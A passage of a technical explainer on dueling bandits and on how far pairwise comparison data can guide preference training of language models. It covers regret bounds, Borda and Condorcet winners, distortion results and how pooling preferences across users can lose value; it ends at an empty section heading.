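The win rate here is linear in the gap. Take three options worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. Against an opponent worth 0.7 they win 55%, 50% and 25% of the time, and against an opponent worth 0.2 they win 80%, 75% and 50%. Changing the opponent shifts all three rates by the same amount, so the differences between them are always half the differences in value. The learner can therefore hold one option fixed, count each win as a reward of 1 and each loss as 0, and let an ordinary bandit algorithm choose the other option. One such algorithm is UCB, which adds a bonus to each option's average reward, larger for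 options tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total.

With the gaps halved, UCB needs about four times as many trials to tell two options apart. But regret here is based on the average value of the two options shown, so a poor challenger adds half as much regret when its opponent is the best option. Together these changes roughly double the regret for a run of any length.

The fixed opponent also has to be good, or the learner will keep incurring regret. Ailon and colleagues' method MultiSBM runs a separate copy of UCB for each possible opponent, and each round's challenger becomes the next round's opponent. As the challengers improve, so do the opponents, and the best option soon plays on both sides. Over a long enough run, the total regret of the $K$ copies matches that of a single UCB up to a constant, rather than being $K$ times as large. *Dueling Bandits* (2022) later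 cut MultiSBM's regret by about half.

Comparisons can't do fundamentally better than scores, either. A learner who sees numerical rewards can play two options, use the formula above to pick a winner from their rewards, and give that result to a dueling algorithm. This at most doubles the regret, so the known lower bounds on regret for ordinary bandits also apply to dueling algorithms, up to that factor of two.

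All of this assumes that the link is a straight line. With a logistic curve, the options' win rates differ less when the opponent is very weak or very strong. Ailon and colleagues also ran simulations with curved links, six options and up to 32,000 rounds. Sparring performed best in every simulated case. In this method, two bandit algorithms each choose one option, and the algorithm whose option wins gets the reward. They had no proof for Sparring in this setting.

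### Continuous settings and changing losses

If the options are settings of a dial, the learner can compare two nearby ones. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, August 2026) allows the loss to change arbitrarily from round to round, as when the weather changes the best thermostat setting. It measures regret by comparing the average loss of the two settings tried with the loss of the best fixed setting in hindsight.

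In each round, their simplest method picks a random direction and compares two settings at equal distances on either side of the current one. It then moves towards the winner by $D/\sqrt{t}$, where $D$ is the width of the allowed range and $t$ is the round number. Choosing the distance involves a trade-off like the one in Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong's gradient estimator, but here a large distance also makes the learner use poor settings. For a run of $T$ rounds, the best distance is proportional to $T^{-1/4}$.

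| Convex losses that are also | Growth of regret | Rounds needed to halve the average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Neither smooth nor strongly convex | $T^{3/4}$ | 16 times as many |
| Strongly convex | $T^{2/3}$ | 8 times as many |
| Smooth | $T^{2/3}$ | 8 times as many |
| Smooth and strongly convex | $\sqrt{T}$ | 4 times as many |

The table leaves out logarithmic factors, and the two smooth cases use a more elaborate method.

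The classic method for learners that see one numerical loss per round also has regret of order $T^{3/4}$. Newer numerical methods achieve about $\sqrt{T}$ for convex losses in general, but Lu and colleagues match that rate only when the loss is both smooth and strongly convex. Their results are upper bounds, so a better comparison method might still match it for other convex losses.

Lu and colleagues allow a curved link, provided its curvature is limited and its slope at a gap of zero is known and nonzero. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone links both qualify. The link for an overseer who hardly notices small differences doesn't, because it is flat at a gap of zero.

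An older simulation suggests that observing only the winners may add little regret in practice. Yue and Joachims had proposed a similar method for a fixed objective, and they tested it with 50 adjustable parameters. Its average regret was very similar to that of a rival method that received the exact win probability in every round, and on some problems it did better than one version of the rival.

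### Near-certain winners

Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing two options gives very little information about how far apart their values are when one is nearly certain to win. Earlier regret bounds often allowed for the worst case by multiplying the main term by $1/\sigma'(2B)$, where the options' values lie between $-B$ and $B$ and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve. This factor grows like $e^{2B}$ and is about 22,000 for $B = 5$.

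In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues remove this factor from the main term. They study problems in which each round has a context, such as a user's prompt, that affects which option is best. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, first picks the option that looks best on the evidence so far. It then picks an opponent that also looks good, but whose gap in value from the first option would be very different under some other plausible estimate.

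Showing two good options keeps regret low and makes the answers more informative about differences in value. If both options are close to the best, their values are close to each other, and the logistic curve is steepest where the difference is near zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore count the regret of both options, even where only the first one matters in the end.

If an option's value is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the regret is at most of order

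$$d\sqrt{BT} + \frac{d^2B^2}{[\sigma'(2B)]^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The exponential factor is now in the second term, which hardly grows with $T$. It can still be enormous. With ten features and $B = 1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term overtakes the second after about 800,000 rounds. With $B = 5$, that takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds, so the improved guarantee says little about any real run with such large gaps. SI-CDB may do better than its guarantee, but its exact form requires a demanding search over all plausible value functions in every round.

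### What "best" means without values

The results for straight-line and logistic links assume that each option has a value and that win rates depend only on the gap between two options' values. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B always beats C. No set of values fits these win rates under such a link, because A would have to be worth at least as much as B and so should beat C at least as often as B does.

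A is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option more than half the time. An option's Borda score is its average win rate against all the others. Here the scores are 51% for A, 74.5% for B and 24.5% for C, so B is the Borda winner. When win rates do follow from values through one increasing link, the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner are the same option.

Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, use a larger version of this example to argue for Borda. A barely beats each of the other options, while B beats everything except A by a wide margin. These win rates would arise if 51% of users ranked the options A, B, C and the other 49% ranked them B, C, A. B is then everyone's first or second choice, and A is last for almost half. A's lead over B is also hard to detect, since a 51% win rate would be two standard errors above one half only after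 about 10,000 comparisons of the two. A few hundred duels would show the difference in Borda scores.

The Borda winner also has a weakness, because it depends on the other options on the list. If the designer removes C, A's score stays at 51% and B's falls to 49%, so A becomes the Borda winner although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If three users rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each user is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. All three Borda scores are 50%. If instead A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, A has the highest Borda score, 60%, even though most people prefer C to A.

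Cycles also occur in real data. Jamieson and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in a Microsoft web-search data set, and *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) describes cyclical preferences as prevalent in practice. Its goal is instead to find the Copeland winner, the option that beats the largest number of others. At least one always exists, but when there are only three options and they form a cycle, all three tie.

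Without any assumption about how win rates are related, the learner may have to examine every pair. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) reports that one general method needs around $K^2$ comparisons for $K$ options. Finding the Borda winner can take fewer. Dueling an option against a random opponent gives a win with probability equal to its Borda score, so an ordinary bandit algorithm can use the wins as rewards. If the best option leads by a fixed amount, the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to $K$, apart from logarithmic factors.

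But random opponents are often poor ones, and showing them adds to the learner's regret. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) proves that this regret can be unavoidable. In the example with A, B and C, a learner that never showed C would see A beat B 51% of the time and could not discover that B has the higher Borda score. It has to keep showing C, even though it may already know that C is the worst option. With $K$ options and a Borda winner that leads by $\Delta$, the regret is of order $K/\Delta^2$, compared with $K/\Delta$ for numerical rewards. For ten options and a lead of 0.1, that is 1,000 against 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

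### Adversarial answers

Users' preferences may change over time, and a fixed set of win rates can't describe such changes. Saha and colleagues consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses each round's win rates in advance. They measure regret against the option with the highest total Borda score. The best achievable regret is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about $\sqrt{KT}$ for ordinary bandits with adversarial rewards. With ten options and a million rounds, these expressions are roughly 21,500 and 3,200.

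The extra regret comes from allowing arbitrary win rates and judging options by their Borda scores; seeing only winners isn't enough to cause it. Ailon and colleagues note that if the options have values and the straight-line link turns those values into choices, Sparring keeps the regret of the numerical algorithms it uses, even if an adversary changes the values every round. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) also considers the Condorcet winner under changing preferences, but assumes that the same option wins at least half its comparisons with every other option in every round. Saha and colleagues had objected that such an assumption defeats the purpose of modelling an adversary.

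An adversary might instead tamper with some of the answers while the true preferences stay fixed. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) shows that if there is a Condorcet winner, average regret per round still falls to zero as long as total corruption grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The learner can therefore recover from any fixed number of false answers, given enough time.

Corrupted answers can still do a lot of damage. For options described by $d$ features, *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) proves that the worst-case regret is at least of order $d\sqrt{T}$ even without corruption, and that $C$ corrupted answers can force a regret of order $dC$. The adversary can do this by replacing the answers about a good option with coin tosses until the learner has tried it $C$ times. The learner doesn't know which option is good,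 so it may have to make that many comparisons for each of about $d$ candidates. Ignoring constants, 1,000 corrupted answers in a million can add as much regret as all the ordinary uncertainty. If 1% of answers are corrupt throughout, the corruption term grows in proportion to $T$, so in the worst case the average regret never falls to zero.

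## Can comparisons on single cases settle trade-offs between cases?

Suppose a change to a language model makes its answer to one prompt 10 points better and its answers to two other prompts 1 point worse each. The change raises the total by 8 points. But if the overseer compares the old and new answers one prompt at a time, the change loses two comparisons out of three, and a developer who counts wins will reject it.

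Now suppose the change makes the first answer only 1 point better. The total falls by 1, so the developer is right to reject the change. But the overseer's three verdicts, all correct, are the same as before, as in Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong's example.

This is consistent with the result of Richtárik and Mahran, whose learner needs about as many comparisons as exact values, because in their setting every answer is about the whole objective. An overseer who could say whether the new model is better overall would accept the change that gains 10 and reject the one that gains 1. The office learner also relied on such answers to find the exchange rate between warmth and fan speed. If one person had judged only the temperature and another only the draught, the learner would have known only which way to turn each control.

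Let $f_x$ be the value of a model's answer to prompt $x$. Error-free comparisons of whole models determine the total value $\sum_x f_x$ up to an increasing function $\varphi$, and the model that maximizes $\varphi\left(\sum_x f_x\right)$ also maximizes $\sum_x f_x$. Comparisons on single prompts determine each $f_x$ only up to its own increasing function $\varphi_x$, so the model that maximizes $\sum_x \varphi_x(f_x)$ may not maximize the total value.

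### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this problem affects every method of preference training that uses only such comparisons. They assume that the developer has preferences between whole models, and that these meet the consistency conditions that let choices between gambles reveal values, with models in place of gambles. The value of a model π is then

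$$V(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the value of that answer, including how much the prompt matters.

Adding a constant to all the values on one prompt doesn't change which model is best, so the developer needn't decide whether a good poem is better than good medical advice. But multiplying those values by ten can change which model is best, so the differences in value within each prompt have to be in the same unit across prompts.

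The theorem states that no algorithm can always pick the best available model if its only data are comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, however many comparisons it gets. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers disagree about which prompt matters more but agree on the better answer to each, so they supply identical data. The algorithm must therefore pick the same model for both developers, and that model is the wrong choice for one of them.

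Choices between gambles on a single prompt don't help either, because they stay the same if all of its values double.

The theorem shows that every algorithm fails for some developer and some set of available models, but it does not measure how often an algorithm fails or how much it loses. It also applies only when the developer has to trade off some prompts against others, because if one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to identify it. Such trade-offs arise because a network has limited capacity and training penalizes large changes to the model.

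Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in a real training run by tracking 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model with DPO. The average penalty fell, but the penalty on 27% of the comparisons rose above its starting level. Every comparison starts with the same penalty in DPO, so an increase means training moved the model towards the answer the labeller had rejected. Some of these increases may reflect trade-offs, but others may come from wrong labels or a failure to generalize to new prompts, so the share of forced trade-offs could be well below 27%.

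### Measuring the loss

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, has a measure of how much a method can lose by seeing only rankings. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced it in 2006 under the name distortion. For a method that picks an option from rankings,

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{values that fit the rankings}} \frac{\text{total value of the best option}}{\text{total value of the option picked}},$$

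where no value is negative. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best option, and a distortion of 5 means that it may get only a fifth of the achievable value.

Suppose the old model's answers in three cases are worth 0, 1 and 1, and the new model's are worth 10, 0 and 0. Majority voting keeps the old model because it wins two of the three cases, even though its total is 2 and the new model's is 10. The distortion, which is the better total divided by the chosen model's total, is 5. If the 10 were 1,000, the distortion would be 500, so it has no upper limit.

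Researchers often rule out such extremes by assuming that the options' values add up to 1 on every prompt. The old model then gets at least ½ on each of the two prompts it wins, for a total of at least 1, while the new model gets at most 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. The distortion is then only 2. Under this assumption, no prompt can have much higher stakes than the others, so any large distortion that remains must have another cause.

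### Training as an election

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, use distortion to study a simplified model of training in which a language model acquires a fixed set of $m$ abilities during its initial training on text. One ability might be to answer directly, and another to work in steps and check each one. The language model converts each prompt into an internal representation, which determines the ability it uses, or the probability of using each one. Later training can change how it represents prompts and how the representation determines these choices or probabilities, but can't add abilities.

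This picture is based on evidence that later training mostly strengthens existing behaviour. For example, training on worked solutions can help even when they contain errors, and reinforcement learning on a single example can work well. The picture doesn't cover training that teaches a model something new.

Prompts that share a representation also share an ability, even if different abilities would suit them better. Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election in which the prompts are the voters and the abilities are the candidates. Each prompt's ranking orders the abilities by how well they answer it. Each representation is a district with one winner, and the learner chooses both the winners and, within limits, the district boundaries. The rankings can all come from one overseer, so the problem doesn't depend on disagreement among people.

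Their simplest example has one district, three prompts and three abilities. These values fit it:

| Ability | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 of 6 |

C has the highest total although it is not the best on any prompt. A wins the most comparisons, so it has the highest Borda score. A Bradley–Terry reward model that gives each ability a single score would also rank A first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that in the best fit to unlimited data, each option's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. An option's predicted rate rises with its score, so the scores follow the Borda order.

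If C were worth 0.5 on every prompt, its total would be 1.5 and A would be the right choice. The rankings would stay the same, so no other rule for combining them could reliably choose between A and C either.

### The square-root bound

Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem exists for every starting model and training algorithm: some set of values always leaves the trained model short of the best achievable one by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{m}$. This is true even if the algorithm can compare any two abilities on any prompt, choose its questions as it goes along, and receive unlimited error-free answers. The bound also holds when the values on every prompt add up to 1, but it requires far more prompts than abilities or representations.

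The proof can be illustrated with 100 abilities:

1. Divide the prompts into ten groups at random. With enough prompts, some division gives every district about the same mixture of groups, however the learner draws the boundaries.
2. Let ability 1 rank first for every prompt in group 1, ability 2 for every prompt in group 2, and so on. The other abilities follow in a fixed order.
3. The learner now chooses its abilities. In each district, at least one of the ten top abilities gets a probability of no more than a tenth. Suppose it is ability 7.
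4. The rankings are compatible with values that make this choice a bad one. For the group 7 prompts in that district, ability 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing. For the other prompts there, every ability is worth about 0.01.

The learner averages about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. A model that used ability 7 throughout the district would average about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 abilities and 100 groups, the ratio is about 51. A learner that received numerical values, even noisy ones, would eventually find the best model.

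The full bound shows when the result applies. With $N$ prompts, $R$ representations and $F$ possible ways of assigning prompts to them, the distortion is at least of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m},\ \frac{N}{\sqrt{N(\log F + R)} + R}\right\}.$$

If a model could distinguish every prompt, it could use its best ability for each one, and rankings would be enough. The second term therefore shrinks as the model becomes more flexible. A network with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has a $\log F$ of up to about $9 \times 10^{10}$. At that value, ignoring constants and $R$, the second term reaches 10 only with about $10^{13}$ prompts.

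Far more prompts than that are possible, but the proof assigns them to groups at random, so two wordings of the same question may need different abilities. In practice, prompts with similar wording usually need similar treatment, which should make training easier than the worst case. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for comparison data, but it doesn't show that typical training loses this much.

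### When errors reveal only ratios

Zhao and colleagues also consider an overseer who makes random errors. They use a version of the Bradley–Terry model with linear scores, in which the chance of choosing an option depends on the ratio of the two values instead of the gap:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{u_i}{u_i + u_j}.$$

An ability worth 0.8 beats one worth 0.2 in 80% of comparisons, and an ability worth 0.008 beats one worth 0.002 just as often. Repeated choices therefore show the ratios between values on one prompt, but not whether that prompt matters.

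The distortion is at least of order $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$, even though errors give the learner more information. The bound is higher because this theorem doesn't require the values on each prompt to add up to 1. If they did, the ratios would determine all the values. Like Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, but unlike the square-root bound, this result therefore depends on prompts having different stakes.

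### Adding a few numbers

Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a small number of numerical scores to the comparisons. They base this on a voting result in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019), where the organizer of an election already has every voter's full ranking of $m$ candidates and can also ask voters how much particular candidates are worth to them.

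Each voter first reports the value of their favourite candidate. The method then uses bisection to find the lowest-ranked candidate in the voter's ranking worth at least about half as much. It repeats the search for a quarter, an eighth and so on, down to about $1/m$ of the favourite's value. It assigns each candidate between two thresholds the lower value, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

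There are about $\log_2 m$ thresholds, and each search takes about $\log_2 m$ questions. With 1,024 candidates, each voter gives about 100 numerical answers instead of 1,024, and the distortion stays below 4.

| Numerical answers per voter | Distortion grows like |
|---|---|
| None, without randomness in the choice | $m^2$ |
| None, with randomness in the choice | about $\sqrt{m}$ |
| One | $m$ |
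| Order $\log m$ | $\sqrt{m}$ |
| Order $\log^2 m$ | constant |

Only the first two rows assume that each voter's values add up to 1. If every answer is within a constant factor of the truth rather than exact, only the constants in the results get worse. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) records a conjecture that order $\log m$ answers per voter would be enough for constant distortion.

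The theorem concerns a single election, but its argument also works for routing, because a model can always send every prompt to the same ability. Each prompt is a voter, however, so the method needs a separate set of answers for each one. With a million prompts and 1,024 abilities, it would need about 100 million numerical answers. A real learner would have to ask about a sample of prompts and generalize to the rest, which the theorem doesn't cover.

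Amanatidis and colleagues show that if each voter's values add up to 1, on the order of $\log^2 m$ questions such as "is A worth at least twice as much as B?" are also enough. Without that assumption, the answers don't show how large each voter's stakes are, and neither do linear scores.

### The backtracking test

Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking is a real ability like C in their example. A model backtracks when it stops to reconsider an earlier step in its reasoning. This makes answers longer but sometimes catches an error. They had a model classify the backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's answers to ten questions, and found that most of it served no purpose. They concluded that models can't tell when backtracking is necessary, and so have to use it nearly everywhere or hardly at all.

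They also inserted the word "not" every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) into models' reasoning as it was being generated. An ordinary chat model's accuracy fell from 40% to 28%, while a related model trained on reasoning examples stayed at 56%. They took this as evidence that reasoning models learn strategies for recovering from errors.

To test whether comparisons discourage backtracking, researchers took 50 questions from each of the LiveBench and MATH test sets. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered every question ten times. The researchers discarded the wrong answers, then picked one correct answer with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro chose between the two after receiving either standard labelling instructions or a short request for the better answer.

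| Backtracking answer and instructions | LiveBench: backtracking / direct preferred | MATH: backtracking / direct preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Longest, standard | 41% / 52% | 22% / 78% |
| Longest, short | 30% / 70% | 6% / 94% |
| Shortest, standard | 44% / 56% | 28% / 72% |
| Shortest, short | 30% / 70% | 22% / 78% |

The direct answer was always the shortest one available. Pairing it with the shortest backtracking answer reduced the effect of length, and the labeller still preferred the direct answer. But the samples were small. A figure of 41% can't come from 50 pairs, so some questions must have failed to produce both kinds of correct answer. All the LiveBench percentages fit 27 pairs. If that was the number, 41% and 52% correspond to 11 and 14 pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

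A larger sample still wouldn't show that comparisons undervalue backtracking, because the test used only pairs in which both answers were correct. This excluded the questions on which backtracking would have turned a wrong answer into a right one. On the remaining questions, the labeller may have been right to prefer the direct answer. In the three-prompt example, this would be like measuring the two small losses but not the gain of 10. If the test had included those excluded questions, backtracking might have won more comparisons.

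The test also used no human labellers, and nobody trained a model on the resulting choices. It still suggests that a labeller who sees only correct answers will tend to penalize backtracking. A program that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one would avoid this problem, because its scores mean the same thing on every question.

### Can choice errors reveal the stakes?

One reply to these results is that preference training already infers how much better one output is than another from how often the overseer errs. Take the change that gains 10 on one prompt and loses 1 on each of two others. If the overseer follows the Bradley–Terry model with a noise level of 1 on every prompt, the change wins 99.995% of comparisons on the first prompt and 27% on each of the others. With enough answers, the learner infers gaps of 10, −1 and −1 and accepts the change.

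Given the two losses, it only has to establish that the gain is larger than 2, without measuring the gap of 10 precisely. A gap of 2 would produce 25 wins out of 25 only about 4% of the time, so that result would be good evidence of a larger gap.

This works only if the noise level is the same on every prompt. Suppose the first prompt is a medical question that the overseer finds hard to judge, so the noise level there is 10. The change then wins only 73% of comparisons on that prompt. The learner therefore infers gaps of 1, −1 and −1 and rejects the change.

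In Whitfill and Slocum's example of the opposite problem, nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. The two win rates are about the same, although the second improvement matters far more. The win rate reflects how easy an improvement is to see, which may have little to do with its importance.

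They also point out that most preference data sets contain only one comparison of each pair of answers. A reward model can still estimate a win rate by generalizing from similar pairs, but that rate may reflect variation among the pairs as well as the overseer's errors.

### Can overseers compare whole models?

If the overseer compared whole models, each comparison would take the stakes into account, and the results for comparison oracles would apply. But developers often compare models by win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's answer beats the other's. Win rate still counts single cases, so even with an error-free overseer, the change that raises the total by 8 has a win rate of 33%.

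Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, defend win rates with a proof. They require an evaluation to rise with the chance of winning when there is only one prompt and one answer from each model, and to weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. Only a win rate meets both conditions, though the developer may first apply any increasing function to the probabilities. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, one such function turns the win rate into the average gap in reward.

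This is compatible with Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. Zhang and Ranganath show what comparison data can support without further assumptions. In their framework, a prompt counts more only if it occurs more often. A developer who cares more about a rare medical question than about a common spelling question needs information that the data don't contain.

People can judge units larger than single answers, though not always consistently. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models side by side on each of four topics. They then ranked the conversations, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated how much they would pay for each model. Each participant's ratings and rankings were compared, and they agreed on the best model in only 68.8% of trials.

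| Model, compared with a generic one | Odds of ranking first | Average rating | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the individual's preferences | 1.7 times | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's preferences | 1.6 times | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Given a description of the user | 0.8 times | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

All three measures put the models in the same order, although the top two were too close for the rankings to separate them reliably. The conflict between wins and amounts therefore didn't arise among these models. However, each conversation was a single case, and the participants didn't see how the models behaved with other users.

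Whitfill and Slocum made whole-model judgements easier by using pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. A training formula that used only the labellers' choices on single prompts favoured the model they preferred overall in 83% of 401 cases. A formula that used stated amounts of money did so in 90%. Comparisons on single prompts were usually enough to identify the preferred model in this experiment, but three prompts may not include any with unusually high stakes.

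A labeller might need weeks to decide which of two full-sized models is better. Comparing them on a sample of prompts would save time but could miss rare cases. Suppose a change gains 5,000 points on one prompt in 1,000 and loses 1 point on each of the others, for an average gain of about 4 points. A random sample of 20 prompts would include that one prompt only 2% of the time. Even an overseer who judged each sample as a whole, without error, would reject the change in the other 98% of samples.

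An overseer who knows which cases matter can avoid this by comparing small packages of changes. The developer could ask whether the improvement on the first prompt is worth the losses on the other two. The answer is still a single yes or no, but it reflects the relative stakes of the prompts. By varying the packages, a learner could find the exchange rates between prompts, as the office learner did for warmth and fan speed. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem rules out only relying on comparisons within single prompts, so the missing information doesn't have to come as numbers.

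*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested a simpler comparison, in which the labeller chose between answers to two different prompts. Reward models trained on these choices did better than those trained on choices between answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. But the labeller compared answers rather than improvements, and it was another reward model, which already scored all answers on one scale. A person might have no consistent way to decide whether a poem is better than a piece of medical advice.

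## What happens to strong preferences when many people's votes are pooled?

A learner may also have to trade off different people's preferences. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users prefer answer A to answer B by 3 units, and the other 40% prefer B by 8. B's average value is higher by 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.4 units. If every user follows the Bradley–Terry model with a noise level of 1, a majority user picks A 95.3% of the time and a minority user picks A 0.03% of the time. A therefore wins about 57% of comparisons, despite its lower average value.

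A doesn't win just because more people prefer it. If all the gaps were a tenth as large, B would win.

| Majority's gap | Minority's gap | B's lead in average value | Comparisons won by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 46.9% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.7 | 49.8% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.4 | 57.2% |
| 30 | 80 | 14 | 60.0% |

The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so small preference gaps affect win rates roughly in proportion to their size. In the first row, minority users pick their favourite 69% of the time and majority users only 57% of the time, which is enough to outweigh the majority's numbers. In the third row, both groups pick their favourite almost every time, so the pooled data are close to a count of how many users prefer each option. The minority's gap is 5 units larger than the majority's, but minority users pick their favourite less than 5 percentage points more often. Raising their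 gap from 8 to 8,000 would lower A's share by about a hundredth of a percentage point, because the curve is already almost flat at 8.

A reward model fitted to these choices would score A 0.29 higher than B, and the next stage of training enlarges that lead. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that this training raises the vote ratio to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, odds of 1.33 to 1 become 18 to 1, so the trained model gives answer A about 95% of the time.

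### How much value can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. In their model each user values every option somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. Let $G$ be the largest possible gap divided by the noise level. If each user answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion (the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the value achieved) below

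$$D(G) = \frac{G}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-G}}{1-e^{-G}}$$

when there are many options, however many users take part. This is 1.08 for a $G$ of 1 and 4.0 for a $G$ of 8. Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6 as a plausible value, because a user would then pick a worthless option over a perfect one 1% of the time. The limit is then about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. It doesn't grow with the number of options, as the bounds for error-free rankings do, because users' errors carry some information about their gaps.

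The proof uses an example with one good option among many. With a $G$ of 4.6, suppose 2.3% of users value a special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.7% value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The first group nearly always chooses the special option, and the second chooses against it only slightly more than half the time, so the two effects cancel and every pair of options has a win rate of 50%. The special option is worth 2.3 times as much as any other on average, but it can't be identified from the data.

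Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit exactly. Among models close enough to the starting model, it looks for one that no other would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than fitting a reward to each answer. These models include the one with the highest average value, $V_{\text{best}}$, so the Nash model must at least tie with it.

A tie limits the loss because the logistic curve never strays too far from a straight line. Its slope at zero is 1/4, and its average slope out to the largest gap is $\ell = (\sigma(G) - 1/2)/G$. In the worst case, the users who gain from the Nash model have small gaps, which count at the steep slope, and those who lose have large gaps, which count at the shallow one. Even then a tie implies

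$$\tfrac{1}{4}V_{\text{Nash}} \ge \ell\, V_{\text{best}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{V_{\text{best}}}{V_{\text{Nash}}} \le \frac{1}{4\ell} = D(G).$$

Nash learning would still choose A in the opening example, since A wins 57% of the time. If each user values the less-liked answer at zero, A gets 1.8 units out of a possible 3.2. The possible value is 1.8 times what A gets, which is within the limit of 4.0 for a $G$ of 8.

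Standard preference training has a worse guarantee than Nash learning. For large $G$, its distortion is at least about $G$, twice the limit for Nash learning, and at most $D(G)^2$, even when the trained model can move any distance from the starting model. It ranks options by Borda score, so an option can rank high because of which other options it was compared with in the data.

### Comparisons with the wrong opponents

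When training also has to stay close to the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with $G$. Here is a version of Gölz and colleagues' construction for a $G$ of 10:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

Suppose the starting model almost never gives C, the best answer, and the limit on how far training can move the model prevents that from changing. The choice is then between A and B. A is worth 500 times as much as B and wins 73% of direct comparisons with it.

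Now suppose C appears in the comparison data 22,000 times as often as A or B. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from their comparisons with C, which both almost always lose. A wins 0.022% of them and B wins 0.025%, because of the one user in 5,000. The reward model therefore scores B higher, and training moves towards B. Nash learning would compare A and B directly and choose A.

If the two options in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion of standard training has no upper limit for any $G$. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

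*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favorable to standard training. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the starting model gives. When the two sources match, the distortion of a version of training that caps the fitted rewards grows in proportion to $G$, as it does for Nash learning. If they don't match, the distortion in a representative case is also multiplied by roughly the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two sources' answer probabilities. Developers can therefore avoid the worst of the problem by collecting comparisons between the starting model's own answers.

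Less extreme sampling effects may be fairly common. Shirali and colleagues studied 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Respondents had not compared the options in pairs, so the researchers estimated how much different groups valued each option and calculated the ranking that standard training would produce. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions, including the top choice for 136, but made no difference for the other 80%. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from one set of options to another was enough to change the ranking.

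### Following only the majority's direction

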